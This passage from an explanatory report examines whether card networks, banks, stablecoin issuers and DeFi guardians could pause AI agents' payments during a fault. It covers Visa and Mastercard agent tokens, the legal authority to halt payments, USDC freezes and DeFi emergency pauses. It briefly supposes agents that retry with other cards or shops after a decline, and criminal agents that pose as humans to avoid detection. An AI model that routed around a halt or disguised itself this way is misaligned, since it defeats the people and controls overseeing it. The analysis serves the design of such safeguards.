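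The user then tells the agent what to buy and confirms the instruction with the passkey. The agent asks Visa for credentials to pay a particular shop a particular amount, and passes them to the shop, which requests authorisation in the usual way. According to Visa's product page, which describes the service as still in development, Visa compares the agent's request with the user's instruction, and then the shop's request with the agent's.

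Visa could therefore halt agents at two points. If it stopped issuing credentials, agents couldn't start new purchases, but those that already had credentials could still use them. If it also declined the shops' requests, it would stop those agents too. In both cases, unlike the early x402 sellers, the shop would learn before releasing the goods that the payment had failed.

Mastercard's equivalent is Agent Pay, which it launched in April 2025. Mastercard requires agents to register and pass verification before they can pay. In New Zealand's first Agent Pay transaction, an agent bought cinema tickets with a debit card issued by the bank Westpac. Mastercard reports that Westpac, the cinema and the cinema's acquirer could all see that an agent had made the payment. With that information, Westpac could decline agents' payments while still letting customers use their cards themselves.

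Pausing just one provider is harder. Visa allows a company it calls an agent enabler to connect many smaller agent providers under a single Token Requestor ID, the number that identifies whoever asked for a token. The smaller providers have no ID of their own, so a bank that blocked the enabler's ID because of a fault in one provider would cut off all of them. The enabler tells Visa on every call which provider it is acting for, so Visa could probably block only the faulty one. A bank could do so only if Visa passed that information on.

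The new systems also limit the damage an agent can do before anyone decides to halt its payments. Visa's credentials cover one amount at one shop, so an agent that malfunctions after receiving them can't spend more than that. Agent Pay for Machines, a Mastercard service for automated business payments, enforces spending limits in software. If a company runs 1,000 agents with a limit of $100 a day each, a fault that affects all of them can cost it at most $100,000 that day, however slowly people respond. Mastercard's service handles both cards and stablecoins, so Mastercard might be able to stop an agent from switching between the two, at least if the agent makes all its payments through it.

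### Who has the authority?

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agents' payments on 18 April 2026. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal briefings, Visa requires agent providers to register with the network, verify and authenticate the user's instructions, enforce controls that match what the user allowed, and keep records of each transaction. The summary also says that Visa and Mastercard both wanted to slow adoption. These requirements are conditions for taking part, and the summary does not mention any power to suspend all agents at once.

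Visa's authority over a single provider looks firmer. The general terms for its developer platform let Visa suspend or terminate a developer's account at any time and at its sole discretion. The terms are not specific to agents, and closing a developer account may not by itself stop live payments. But Visa approves every provider and checks every agent's signature, and it could presumably stop doing so. Mastercard's (2026) main rulebook has a section on terminating the participation of its customers, which are mainly banks and payment companies. Terminating a bank would affect far more than agents' payments, because a bank that lost its licence could no longer issue Mastercards to anybody.

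It therefore remains unsettled whether either network may lawfully suspend all agents' payments. Even if the contracts allow it, someone at Visa would have to order the suspension, whereas a stock-market halt is automatic. That person would probably have incomplete information and would be refusing thousands of legitimate purchases along with the bad ones.

Banks have clearer authority over their own cards. According to the same summary on Mondaq, American banks may restrict or forbid agents' use of their cards. The summary also describes a rule under which customers who give an agent their card or account details are generally responsible for what it does with them until they tell the bank that the agent's permission has ended. This gives banks a reason to act fast when a customer asks them to cut off an agent.

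Banks have less reason to act without such a request. A credit-card customer can dispute goods that were not delivered as agreed, and according to the summary, the shop then bears the loss in practice. An issuer that paused agents' payments would annoy its own customers to protect shops, most of which are other banks' clients. The acquirer has a stronger motive because it deals with the shops directly and may penalise or drop those with too many disputes.

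Thousands of banks issue cards. If each decided for itself whether to pause agents' payments, the result would resemble the scattered pauses of May 2010. Some cards would still work, and agents with several cards would switch to those. The card networks could act together more easily because there are few of them, but they compete with each other.

Lawyers who advise companies on agents treat an emergency stop as something their clients still have to arrange. A second briefing on Mondaq tells general counsel to find out who can suspend a compromised agent's credentials, and how quickly. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* suggests companies may need both technical and contractual means to suspend an agent immediately when it behaves abnormally.

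### What six banks proposed

On 22 September 2026, six banks (NatWest, ING, Capital One, Bank of America, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB) published *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*, a set of principles covering transparency, safety, privacy and data, choice, and interoperability. The principles are voluntary and have no timetable, according to InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026, in Greek).

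InfoCom's account does not mention a joint pause. The nearest proposals are that customers should control what their agents may do, and that payment companies should cooperate to prevent, detect and respond to fraud. Customers could stop their agents one at a time, if each customer noticed the problem. Cooperation on fraud is more promising, because banks that already exchanged warnings about agents would have the start of a shared danger sign. The banks also want auditable records of what customers asked for, which would help to sort out a wave of faulty purchases afterwards but wouldn't stop it.

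The principle of choice could even be an argument against a halt. The banks object to unjustified restrictions on which services customers may use, and list limits on agents' access to platforms as a risk. A short emergency pause might well be justified, but a provider whose agents were working properly would have grounds to complain, especially if a bank had a competing agent.

The banks also complain that liability for agents' mistakes is unclear, as PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports. They want it assigned according to where the risk or error arose. If the industry adopted this rule, a bank that ignored an obvious fault might have to share the cost, so it would have more reason to pause payments. The group plans a further paper on how to apply the principles, according to The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles*.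 That paper would be a good place to propose a shared procedure for pausing payments.

### What a card halt would miss

Agents don't have to use the new tokens. TimesLIVE's *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* (2026) reports the six banks' warning that some agents ask customers for their card details and enter them directly into websites. A pause on labelled payments would miss these purchases. To stop them, a bank would have to guess which customers had given their card details to agents, then block all of those customers' online payments.

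The share of agents' card payments that carry a label may be small, though nobody has published a reliable figure. Visa (2026) announced only in July that agents had begun making live purchases at participating shops across Europe. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports a survey of 100 senior finance and risk staff, which found that UK retailers already believe agents are buying on their sites. They may be mistaken, since an agent in an ordinary browser is hard to tell from a person. If they are right, many of those agents are probably paying with ordinary card details.

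A halt on labelled payments would not stop criminals' agents, because criminals have every reason to avoid the label. The second Mondaq briefing describes AI agents that test stolen cards through real browser sessions and home internet connections, so that they look like human shoppers. It cites the fraud-prevention company Signifyd, which found 175 per cent more AI-driven card-testing attacks in the first four months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Signifyd sells protection against such attacks, so its figure deserves some caution. A halt would work much better against an accident, such as a faulty update that makes a registered provider's agents buy the same thing repeatedly.

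Shops could close part of this gap by refusing automated visitors that lack a valid signature. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* explains that shops can check an agent's signature against Visa's registry of approved agents. But a shop would lose genuine customers if it blocked everything that looked automated, and the check would help less as agents got better at imitating people.

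Sellers also charge the card for many purchases long after the agent makes them. A cloud company may let an agent rent machines all month and charge the owner's card once at the end. Other sellers take payment in advance. If A's owner puts $50 into an account with a data seller that charges a cent per request, A can make 5,000 requests before the card is needed again, and a card halt during that time would not interrupt any of them. Companies that buy on invoice may pay by bank transfer weeks later, after the fault is over.

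Even a successful decline stops only the payment. Software that has to complete a task may try again, use another card or look for a different shop, where a person might give up. As with x402, mass retries could themselves cause problems. The agents can also still send messages and use free services, so a faulty instruction that spreads through those would keep spreading even if every card payment failed.

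## Could stablecoin issuers stop agents' payments on blockchains?

Nearly every x402 payment uses USDC, which can be transferred only through Circle's smart contract. Circle can therefore stop payments that don't pass through a bank or card network, either by blocking a single address or by pausing every transfer of the token.

### Two switches in one contract

Circle describes both powers in the contract's design document and controls the key for each. The blacklister key adds addresses to a block list. A blocked address can neither send nor receive USDC, but other addresses are unaffected. The pauser key stops all transfers, and also stops Circle from creating or destroying tokens. During a pause, Circle can still edit the block list and replace the contract's code, because it may need to do either to fix the problem that prompted the pause.

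An agent's x402 payment goes through transferWithAuthorization, a function that carries out a transfer the payer has signed. Under the contract's source code, Circle's *FiatToken V2.2* (2023), the transfer fails if Circle has paused the contract or if the payer or payee is on the block list, even if the signature is valid.

| Function | What it does | Checks for a pause? | Checks the block list? |
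|---|---|---|---|
| transferWithAuthorization | Carries out a signed transfer, whoever submits it | Yes | Yes, payer and payee |
| receiveWithAuthorization | Does the same, but only if the payee submits it | Yes | Yes, payer and payee |
| approve and permit | Let another address spend the holder's tokens later | Yes | No |
| cancelAuthorization | Cancels a signed transfer that has not yet gone through | Yes | No |

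During a pause, agent A's owner could not cancel a payment that A had already signed, and the payment could still go through after the pause if it had not expired.

The contract does not check who submits a signed transfer. If Circle blocked a facilitator's address, the facilitator could no longer receive USDC or use any it held, but it could still submit other people's payments. To stop those payments, Circle would have to block the buyers or the sellers, or pause the token for everybody.

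Circle currently cannot pause agents' payments alone. It can replace its stablecoin's code, so it could add a separate pause for signed transfers, but other businesses use signed transfers too. Based on Ling and colleagues' figures for Base, such a pause would have stopped about $16 of other payments for every dollar of x402 payments.

### Blocking money and blocking agents

An address block works better against stolen money than against a faulty agent. The money stays stuck at the blocked address, but the agent's owner can create a new address for free and put other money in it. A blocked seller can also create a new address and quote it in its next reply.

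Suppose a bad update makes 10,000 agents buy useless data, and each agent has its own wallet with $20 in it. Circle would have to identify all 10,000 addresses and add them to the list, then remove them once the owners had fixed the fault. If the agents were all buying from the same seller, Circle could instead stop the purchases by blocking that seller's address, at least until the seller changed it.

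### How long a freeze takes

Circle can block an address with a single transaction. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, has a slower procedure. On Ethereum, one key holder proposes blocking an address, and other key holders must approve the proposal before it takes effect. In the meantime, anyone watching the blockchain can see the proposal, including the owner of the address.

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*, studied freezes on Ethereum from November 2017 to August 2025. They found 116 episodes in which owners moved money out after Tether proposed a freeze but before it was executed, for a total of $73.7 million. The median delay was 5.3 hours. A fault that doubled every ten minutes could double more than thirty times in that time.

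AMLBot's *Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals* (2025) estimates that over $78 million escaped this way across Ethereum and Tron, another blockchain, and describes a case with a 44-minute gap. According to Newsio (2025), AMLBot attributed only $28.5 million of this to Ethereum. That is far below Wu and colleagues' figure for nearly the same period, so the size of the loss is uncertain. On Tron, fewer than 5 per cent of blocked wallets had used the delay to move money.

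The extra approvals make it harder for a thief or a rogue employee with one stolen key to freeze honest users. Tether could reduce the delay without giving up this protection if its key holders approved freezes privately and published their approvals together.

Even a freeze that needs only one transaction has to compete for a place on the blockchain. On Ethereum, the companies that assemble blocks usually favour transactions that pay higher fees. In one case that Wu and colleagues describe, a freeze had been waiting in the public queue for 22 minutes when the owner of the funds sent a competing transfer. The owner offered a much higher fee and moved 100,000 USDT within ten seconds, while the freeze waited for more than three hours. Eight other Tether freezes failed because the company had not allowed enough for the cost of running them.

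But last-minute races like this are rare. Wu and colleagues found only nine cases in which an owner moved money in the last four minutes before a freeze, all involving USDT. Much more money left days or months earlier. At least 7.3 per cent of the USDT addresses in their filtered data, and 18.7 per cent of the USDC addresses, were already empty when the block took effect. The USDC figure comes from only 123 addresses, but it suggests that a fast freeze helps little if the issuer is too slow to notice the problem or decide what to do.

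### The record so far

Published totals differ a great deal because analysts cover different blockchains and exclude different cases.

| Source | Coverage | Addresses | Amount frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | USDT on Ethereum, to August 2025, filtered | 1,990 | $1.41 billion |
| Wu and colleagues | USDC on Ethereum, to August 2025, filtered | 123 | $108 million |
| *StableAML* | USDT, cumulative | not given | over $4 billion |
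| *StableAML* | USDC, cumulative | not given | over $1 billion |
| EMM Legal | USDT, 12 months to about mid-2026 | 4,858 | over $2.24 billion |

Wu and colleagues started with 2,418 USDT addresses and 341 USDC addresses. They excluded some, including those the issuer later unblocked, to study deliberate evasion. *StableAML* (2026), a paper on detecting money laundering, takes its larger totals from earlier research.

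Few of these freezes were temporary. According to EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, Tether has removed only 3.6 per cent of addresses from its block list, and it destroyed more than half of the USDT it froze in 2025. A circuit breaker would have to unfreeze nearly every address within minutes or hours, and neither company has shown that it can do this for thousands of them.

Most freezes also lack a legal basis that outsiders can check. Of the 2,113 addresses in the filtered data, Wu and colleagues could match only 41 to the US Treasury's sanctions list and another 139 to published court proceedings. Other freezes may have followed confidential police requests. In January 2026 Tether made its largest freeze up to then, of $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company, according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026).

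### Too slow for Drift

On 1 April 2026 hackers stole $285 million from Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain. Investigators suspect North Korea. The hackers converted much of the money to USDC. They sent about $232 million of it to Ethereum over six hours, in more than 100 transactions, and Circle, which issues USDC, did not freeze it.

The hackers had used Circle's own service for moving USDC between blockchains, as The Defiant's *Circle's Impossible 230M USDC Choice* points out. The service destroys tokens on one blockchain, Circle confirms this with a digital signature, and the service creates new tokens on the other. Circle could presumably have withheld its signature as well as blocked the addresses. Once the USDC reached Ethereum, the hackers swapped it for ether, which has no issuer to freeze it.

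Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, said that a private company would face a "moral quandary" if it froze money at its own discretion (Kubinec, 2026, *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift*). In *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026), Circle says it freezes USDC only when the law compels it to. It acknowledges that it has the tools to act faster and asks for legislation to protect issuers that use them. It also suggests that trading and lending services build their own circuit breakers.

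Critics thought Circle already had enough legal protection to freeze suspicious money. Austin Campbell, an economist quoted in The Defiant, argued that American bank-secrecy law protects companies that do so in good faith. A Drift investor brought a class action against Circle on 14 April. Gizmodo reports that ZachXBT, who traces stolen cryptocurrency, accused Circle of doing too little in fifteen cases since 2022, involving more than $420 million.

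Nine days before the theft, Circle froze 16 wallets in connection with a sealed US civil case. CryptoSlate's *Circle under fire as $230M in stolen USDC flows unblocked* describes them as legitimate accounts. Circle's rule may explain why it froze these wallets but not the stolen money, if it had a legal order only for the wallets. If so, the rule is a poor basis for a circuit breaker, because a fault among agents would almost certainly spread faster than a court could act.

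The payment company Conduit is suing Tether for blocking a wallet with $2.76 million for more than a year, according to Vedomosti's opinion column *Криптовалюта с выключателем* (2026). Tether had linked the wallet to a Brazilian investigation of one of Conduit's former clients. Conduit claims that the wallet had nothing to do with the case and that the police had not asked about it. Tether has also been criticized for doing too little, journalists at ICIJ have reported, because wallets of the Cambodian group Huione were still moving large sums of USDT while American authorities were trying to cut the group off from the financial system.

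### Within hours for Binance

The theft from Binance on 29 October 2026 was more than twenty times as large. Binance put the affected assets at about $6.34 billion. *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) reports that the exchange asked two other companies for help as the money was leaving.

Daodu (2026) reports in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* that the two issuers froze about $2.4 billion within hours of the hack, though not all of the wallets belonged to the hackers. According to F-NEWS's *Nach dem Binance-Hack*, Circle confirmed freezing about $1.1 billion of USDC and said it had coordinated with law enforcement. Coordination sounds like a looser standard than the legal compulsion Circle had insisted on in April.

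A worldwide freezing order from a court in Abu Dhabi became public only on 18 November, almost three weeks after the theft. According to *Stablecoins* (2026), an article on a German investors' site, the order required 18 companies, including Circle, to keep existing freezes in place. The court file listed $2.50 billion in USDT, $826 million in USDC (less than Circle's own figure) and $1.42 billion in bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze.

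The Binance case is the better evidence of what issuers can do in an emergency. They can evidently block a lot of money in a few hours when the victim is a large company that knows its losses and asks for help. A fault among agents might instead have thousands of small victims, none of whom lost enough to notice.

### The duty to be able to freeze

The U.S. Congress's *GENIUS Act* (2025) allows American companies to issue payment stablecoins only if they can and will obey lawful orders to seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of their tokens. They must also be able to block and reject transactions that break the law. American platforms may offer a foreign company's stablecoin only if that company can and will obey such orders.

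Under the Act, a lawful order must be final, come from a court or an authorised federal agency, be open to review or appeal, and identify the tokens or accounts to block "with reasonable particularity". A list of addresses would easily meet that last requirement. An order to stop all AI agents' payments might fail it, because nobody has a list of agents' addresses. The Act also preserves the Treasury's existing power to restrict transactions in dollar stablecoins. That power might allow a broader halt, but it is doubtful whether it would cover an ordinary software fault.

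In April 2026 two Treasury agencies, FinCEN and OFAC, proposed detailed rules for stablecoin issuers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FinCEN, OFAC Proposed Rule on Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) explains that an issuer's duty to block payments would extend beyond its own customers, so it would cover a payment from A to B. Seizure warrants would count as lawful orders, according to Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). But issuers would not have to monitor transfers between other people, as the law firm Sidley notes, so Circle would have to be able to stop A's payment but would have no duty to detect a problem with it.

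The rules would take effect 12 months after the agencies issued a final version, according to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm. The Treasury has since proposed similar requirements for foreign issuers and is considering whether platforms should check that a token's code allows the token to be frozen (O'Donoghue, in *Foreign stablecoins face new US compliance hurdle under GENIUS Act proposal*).

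The European Union regulates stablecoin issuers under its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), and Circle issues USDC under both American and EU law. The Defiant argues that neither settles whether an issuer must screen transfers that pass through its own service for moving stablecoins between blockchains, as Drift's money did.

### Pausing the whole token

Pausing a whole USDC contract would be much faster than blocking thousands of addresses. One transaction from Circle's pauser key would stop every transfer in the contract, and Circle would not need to know which addresses belonged to agents. Each blockchain has its own USDC contract, so Circle could probably pause USDC on Base without pausing it elsewhere.

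According to Circle's design document, the pause is for a serious bug or a stolen key. A government that wanted a pause for another reason would have to persuade Circle or find a legal power to compel it. Neither Circle nor Tether seems ever to have stopped all transfers of its main token, so the effects can only be predicted.

Pausing USDC would probably have severe effects. Circle redeems USDC by destroying tokens and paying out dollars, and a pause would prevent it from destroying them. Borrowers could not repay USDC loans from lending contracts, and other traders could not repay failing loans in return for the collateral. If the collateral lost value during the pause, lenders could lose money.

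During a pause, trading contracts could not pay out the USDC they hold. A conventional exchange could still let its customers trade USDC with each other, because it records those trades in its own database, but they could not withdraw the tokens. Holders who feared a long pause might sell for less than a dollar, and because of the magnet effect, they could start selling before the pause began.

USDC in circulation was worth about $78 billion in April 2026, according to Kubinec. The x402 payments that Jin and colleagues counted on Base came to roughly $21,000 a day. Circle seems very unlikely to freeze the whole token to interrupt payments on that scale. It might do so if agents found a way to create USDC without paying for it, but then it would be protecting the token rather than the agents' trading partners.

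### What a facilitator can refuse

Facilitators could halt x402 payments far more selectively than stablecoin issuers could. They can tell which payments use x402, and they could refuse particular buyers, sellers or amounts without affecting any other use of USDC.

Refusals by facilitators would cover most payments at first, because Coinbase, PayAI and Dexter submitted most of the payments that Ling and colleagues counted. If all three refused payments at once, most sellers would have to stop or find an alternative. But the GENIUS Act requires issuers to be able to freeze stablecoins, so it gives facilitators no clear reason to prepare for this.

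Sellers could leave a facilitator because the USDC contract accepts a signed transfer no matter who submits it. If Coinbase refused to submit A's payment, B could send it to another facilitator, or pay the network fee and submit it to the blockchain directly. A would need to sign again only if the authorisation had expired. If a seller programmed its software to try a second facilitator automatically, a refusal by the first would delay the payment by a few seconds at most.

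A short halt might not interrupt much trade. Coinbase has added a way to combine many small x402 payments into one settlement, according to Webeconomia's *Pagamenti agentici* (2026). Sellers who used it could keep delivering data during a halt and collect the money later, if they trusted the buyers' promises to pay.

### Leaving for another token

Thieves already consider the risk of a freeze when they choose tokens. The hackers who stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 avoided USDT, according to The Defiant, while Drift's hackers chose USDC and then ether. Wu and colleagues found that owners who expected a freeze sometimes used automated trading services to swap their stablecoins for ether or for stablecoins without a central issuer.

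Honest users also switch stablecoins after a freeze. According to Vedomosti, after Tether froze the wallets of the Russian exchange Garantex, users switched to A7A5, a rouble stablecoin that neither Tether nor Circle controls. But A7A5 has its own controls, and after American sanctions its administrators destroyed tokens in sanctioned wallets and issued new ones.

Most agents would find it harder to switch tokens during a halt. An agent that held only USDC could not swap it once Circle had paused the contract, and nearly all x402 sellers ask for USDC. An agent that also held ether could keep buying, but only from sellers who had agreed to accept it.

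## How well have emergency pauses worked in decentralized finance?

Decentralized finance (DeFi) consists of trading, lending and similar services that run as smart contracts on blockchains. Customers deal directly with the contracts, without a broker or exchange operator, so DeFi is the closest working example of halts in a market like a decentralized economy of AI agents. Thieves attack DeFi often, so its emergency pauses have been used many times.

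### How a smart contract stops

*The Feasibility of a Smart Contract "Kill Switch"* (2024) explains that Ethereum has no outside switch that stops a smart contract, so developers have to write a way to stop it into the contract itself. They usually use a pause flag, a stored value that is either on or off. In Chainlink's ready-made version, *PausePolicy*, every protected function checks the flag first and rejects the request if the flag is on. On some blockchains, the validators (the operators whose computers approve transactions) can also agree to stop the whole chain or refuse certain addresses.

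A guardian usually holds the right to set a pause flag. This is a person, committee or program with a key that can pause the contract but usually cannot take its funds. A committee often shares a multi-signature key, which works only when enough members sign. According to the financial risk adviser Gauntlet (2023), elected community members hold such a key on the lending service Aave.

A guardian can act quickly because it skips the normal procedure for changes. Many DeFi services belong to a DAO, an organisation whose members vote on changes with tokens. A vote might last three to seven days, and a compulsory delay called a timelock then gives users time to withdraw if they dislike the result. Chainscore Labs, in its guide to designing pauses, suggests that an emergency pause could have a shorter timelock of 24 to 48 hours. Most of the thefts described below were over within two hours, so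 even the shorter delay would have made a pause too late to stop them.

A pause can stop only part of a system. Maple's *Emergency Pause* describes a lending service that can stop all its contracts, a single contract, or everything except a named function. Chainscore Labs recommends that during a pause, lenders block new loans but continue to accept repayments and sell the collateral of borrowers who fail to repay. If a pause also blocked repayments, borrowers couldn't save a failing loan even if they had the money.

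Contracts can also limit how fast money leaves. *Crossroads* (2026), a design for holding assets from several blockchains, proposes a cap on withdrawals to prevent a mass drain. If a contract held $100 million and released at most $5 million an hour, a thief could take no more than $5 million in the first hour, even if the guardian did not respond. But honest customers would share the same limit, and they might rush to withdraw before others used it up. *Capturing Smart Contract Design with DCR Graphs* (2023) describes another method, the speed bump, which delays each withdrawal for a fixed period so that a monitoring system can spot a bad one.

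Some newer systems are designed to make pauses unnecessary. Developers using the Phylax Credible Layer write down outcomes that should never happen, such as a healthy loan becoming a failing one in a single transaction. The blockchain's operator simulates each transaction and drops any that would produce a forbidden outcome. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* reports that Linea, a blockchain, adopted the system in January 2026. The system can't protect against harmful outcomes that developers didn't think to forbid. In 2022, the security company Certora proved several safety properties of an exchange called Balancer, but none ruled out the flaw that thieves used three years later.

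### Balancer, November 2025

Balancer consists of pools, contracts that hold tokens and trade them with anyone at prices a formula sets. In some of its pools, the formula rounded a number down where it should have rounded up, so buyers paid too little. The error was normally tiny, but attackers found a way to shrink a pool's reserves temporarily until the rounding made a large difference. On 3 November 2025, they used this method on pools across several blockchains.

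The timeline below combines Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack*, Rekt News' *Balancer* and AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:45 | The attacks begin |
| 07:46 | Monitoring detects them |
| By about 08:06 | Emergency controls run by the security company Hypernative trigger on every affected network |
| A minute later | The version 6 pools have stopped |
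| About 09:15 | StakeWise, which issues two of the stolen tokens, recovers about $21 million of them |
| About 09:45 | Validators on the blockchain Berachain intervene |
| 10:30 | Certora identifies the flaw |

Hypernative paused the version 6 pools more than two hours before Certora knew what was wrong with them. But nobody could pause the version 5 pools, because the power to do so had expired.

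Balancer deliberately limited how long its pools could be paused. Its original contracts allowed a pause only during their first three months, after which, according to Balancer's *Emergency Pause*, they became "unstoppable". Later pools had a six-month window. After a theft in 2023, a proposal called *Payload PR* argued that a working pause could have prevented all the losses, and asked for a new type of pool with a four-year window. These became the version 6 pools, but nobody could add the longer window to the old ones. In January 2025, Hypernative (2025) asked for the right to pause version 6 pools automatically, and Balancer agreed, according to *Emergency subDAO*, its page on the emergency committee's powers.

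According to AMBCrypto, the thieves took $121.1 million and the pause protected another $19.3 million, about 14 per cent of the combined sum. Large depositors, including Crypto.com, withdrew their money safely afterwards, because a paused Balancer pool stops trading but still allows withdrawals.

AMBCrypto also reports that $45.7 million was "protected or recovered", and subtracts it from the theft to leave $75.4 million with the attackers. But the $19.3 million in the paused pools was never stolen, so it shouldn't be subtracted. Subtracting only the remaining $26.4 million leaves the attackers with about $94.7 million. This nearly matches the $94.8 million that *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* cites from Balancer's own report, so the higher figure is probably right.

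The two versions make an unusually good comparison because they had the same flaw and faced the same attack on the same morning. The comparison is imperfect because the attackers may have started with the version 5 pools for other reasons, such as how much money they held.

Other exchanges had copied Balancer's code, and their owners had to respond separately. Bankless mentions 27 such copies, most of them small. One, Beets, lost $3.4 million on the blockchain Sonic. Sonic's operators froze the suspected attacker's addresses within two hours, but the freeze blocked only direct transfers. The attacker signed permissions that let an unfrozen address spend the tokens, and got away with 78.5 per cent of the money. Berachain did better with a more drastic method. Its validators halted the chain, then changed its rules to take back $12.8 million, AMBCrypto reports.

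### BNB Chain, October 2022

On 6 October 2022 an attacker used a forged proof to withdraw 2 million BNB, then worth nearly $600 million, from a bridge (a service that moves tokens between blockchains). The bridge's operators had no quick way to recover the tokens, so they asked the validators of BNB Smart Chain to stop the entire chain.

BNB Chain (2022) admitted the next day that pausing the chain had taken time. Its staff contacted the 26 active validators, who were in different time zones, one by one. A single conference call stopped Chicago's futures trading faster in March 2020.

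The halt still kept most of the money on the chain. The Block's *BNB Chain resumes service after hacker siphons at least $100 million* cites the security firm SlowMist, which found that $127 million had moved to other blockchains and nearly $429 million remained. By those figures, about 77 per cent of the money was still on BNB Chain when it stopped. Zellic, another security firm, puts the amount that escaped at about $100 million.

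While BNB Chain was halted, nobody could use it for any purpose, including people unconnected to the exploit. It was running again by 06:34 UTC on 7 October, according to Binance's *A Massive Exploit on BNB Chain* (2022). BNB Chain then promised to hold votes on whether to freeze the stolen tokens and how to cover the loss.

### Cetus, May 2025

On 22 May 2025, an attacker exploited a faulty overflow check in Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The check was meant to catch numbers too large for the program to handle. Because it failed, the attacker could deposit almost worthless tokens that the contracts recorded as extremely valuable. According to ITC.ua, the attack began at 10:30:50 UTC, monitoring systems detected it at 10:40, Cetus found the source at 10:53, and it shut its main pools at 10:57:47, about 27 minutes after the attack began.

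About $223 million was gone by the time Cetus paused, according to Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test*. Cetus had still responded about as fast as people could reasonably be expected to.

A second, slower measure saved most of the money. At 12:50 Sui's validators began agreeing to refuse transactions from the attacker's addresses, each by changing a configuration file on its own computers. CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack* reports that the attacker had sent roughly $61 million to Ethereum and that the other $162 million was stuck on Sui. The freeze came nearly two hours after the pause but still held 73 per cent of the money, because the attacker was slow to move it. Other users of Sui could carry on as normal, unlike those of BNB Chain.

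Refusing transactions keeps money where it is but cannot return it. *How Did Sui Freeze $160M from a Hacker?*, by wublock, points out that returning the tokens required the power to reassign somebody's property without their signature. Sui put this to a vote, and validators holding 90.9 per cent of the stake (the tokens that determine voting power) approved it, according to the Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025). The foundation abstained. The money went to a wallet that Cetus, the foundation and a security auditor control jointly, with four of six signatures needed to move it.

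### Late pauses and average results

A pause can also come too late to save any funds from the first attack. In October 2024, thieves compromised the hardware wallets of developers at Radiant Capital, a lending service, and stole about $50 million, starting at 15:46 UTC. Radiant's council paused its contracts on three blockchains but did not contain the theft everywhere until 17:40. It removed the compromised signers from its multi-signature wallet only at 22:10. Euler, another lending service, had no immediate emergency power when it lost $197 million in March 2023. It recovered the money by negotiating with the thief.

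*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* collects 601 technical thefts between 2016 and 2026 in which an emergency power could in theory have helped. People used such a power in only 130 of these thefts, but those 130 accounted for 78 per cent of the losses. The study verified the timing and result of 52 interventions.

| Who acted | Cases | Median time to contain | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
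| Holders of a key | 38 | about 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| A council or committee | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54.4% |
| A vote or the wider community | 5 | days to weeks | 87.8% |

"Success" seems to mean the share of the money saved or recovered, since the study scores the Sui case at 73 per cent. The groups in the table did different jobs, so the table doesn't show that slower methods work better. The votes mostly dealt with money that was already frozen, as in the Sui case. Key holders often had to respond during an attack, when much of the money might already have gone. Nine councils and five votes are also too few to support fine comparisons.

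The times probably also make interventions look faster than they are. The study measures from the first credible alert, so it leaves out any time before someone noticed the theft. The 2022 theft of $625 million from the Ronin bridge went unnoticed for six days. The study also selected the 52 cases for their good records, and people may keep better records of interventions that worked.

It found no sign that narrow halts are less effective than broad ones. Interventions against single accounts or features saved 43.5 per cent on average and took a median of 90 minutes. Those that stopped a whole service or blockchain saved 40.4 per cent and took 114 minutes. These differences could be due to chance, but they give no reason to stop everyone when a narrower halt is available.

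### The dispute over guardian keys

Critics object that a key that can stop a service is dangerous. *Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* (2021) warns that an administrator could pause a contract indefinitely, and that a thief could do the same with a stolen key. A pause key alone would not usually let the thief take money, but the thief could demand a ransom for lifting the pause. *Payload PR*, which asked for Balancer's longer window, conceded that outsiders might coerce Balancer into pausing its pools and removing everyone's right to restart them. Sky, the lending service formerly known as MakerDAO, has given up its emergency shutdown, partly because someone might have triggered it maliciously.

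Guardians can also act on unconfirmed reports. On 24 June 2023 Balancer's emergency committee received a report of a flaw that the developers could neither confirm nor dismiss. The committee put all the pools of one type into recovery mode. This is a milder measure than a pause because it keeps trading open, and it gives depositors a simpler way to withdraw. It later seemed that many of the pools could run safely without recovery mode, but the committee had no right to switch it off and had to ask for that right, according to the proposal on Goverland, a site for DAO votes.

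Critics also say that a service is decentralized in name only if a few people can stop it. The exchange Bybit examined 166 blockchains and reported that 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could add the ability with small changes. VeChain, one of the blockchains Bybit named, protested that its members had voted for its blocklist and that its validators enforced it, so no single administrator held the power. That difference affects how easily one person could abuse the list, though it might not matter to someone whose tokens are blocked.

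Defenders of guardian keys mostly accept these risks and try to limit them. Balancer's guardian can stop trades but cannot take deposits or prevent withdrawals. Curve, another exchange, has an emergency committee that can stop the exchange from issuing new reward tokens but cannot freeze deposits. Such limits reduce what a thief or a government could gain from a key.

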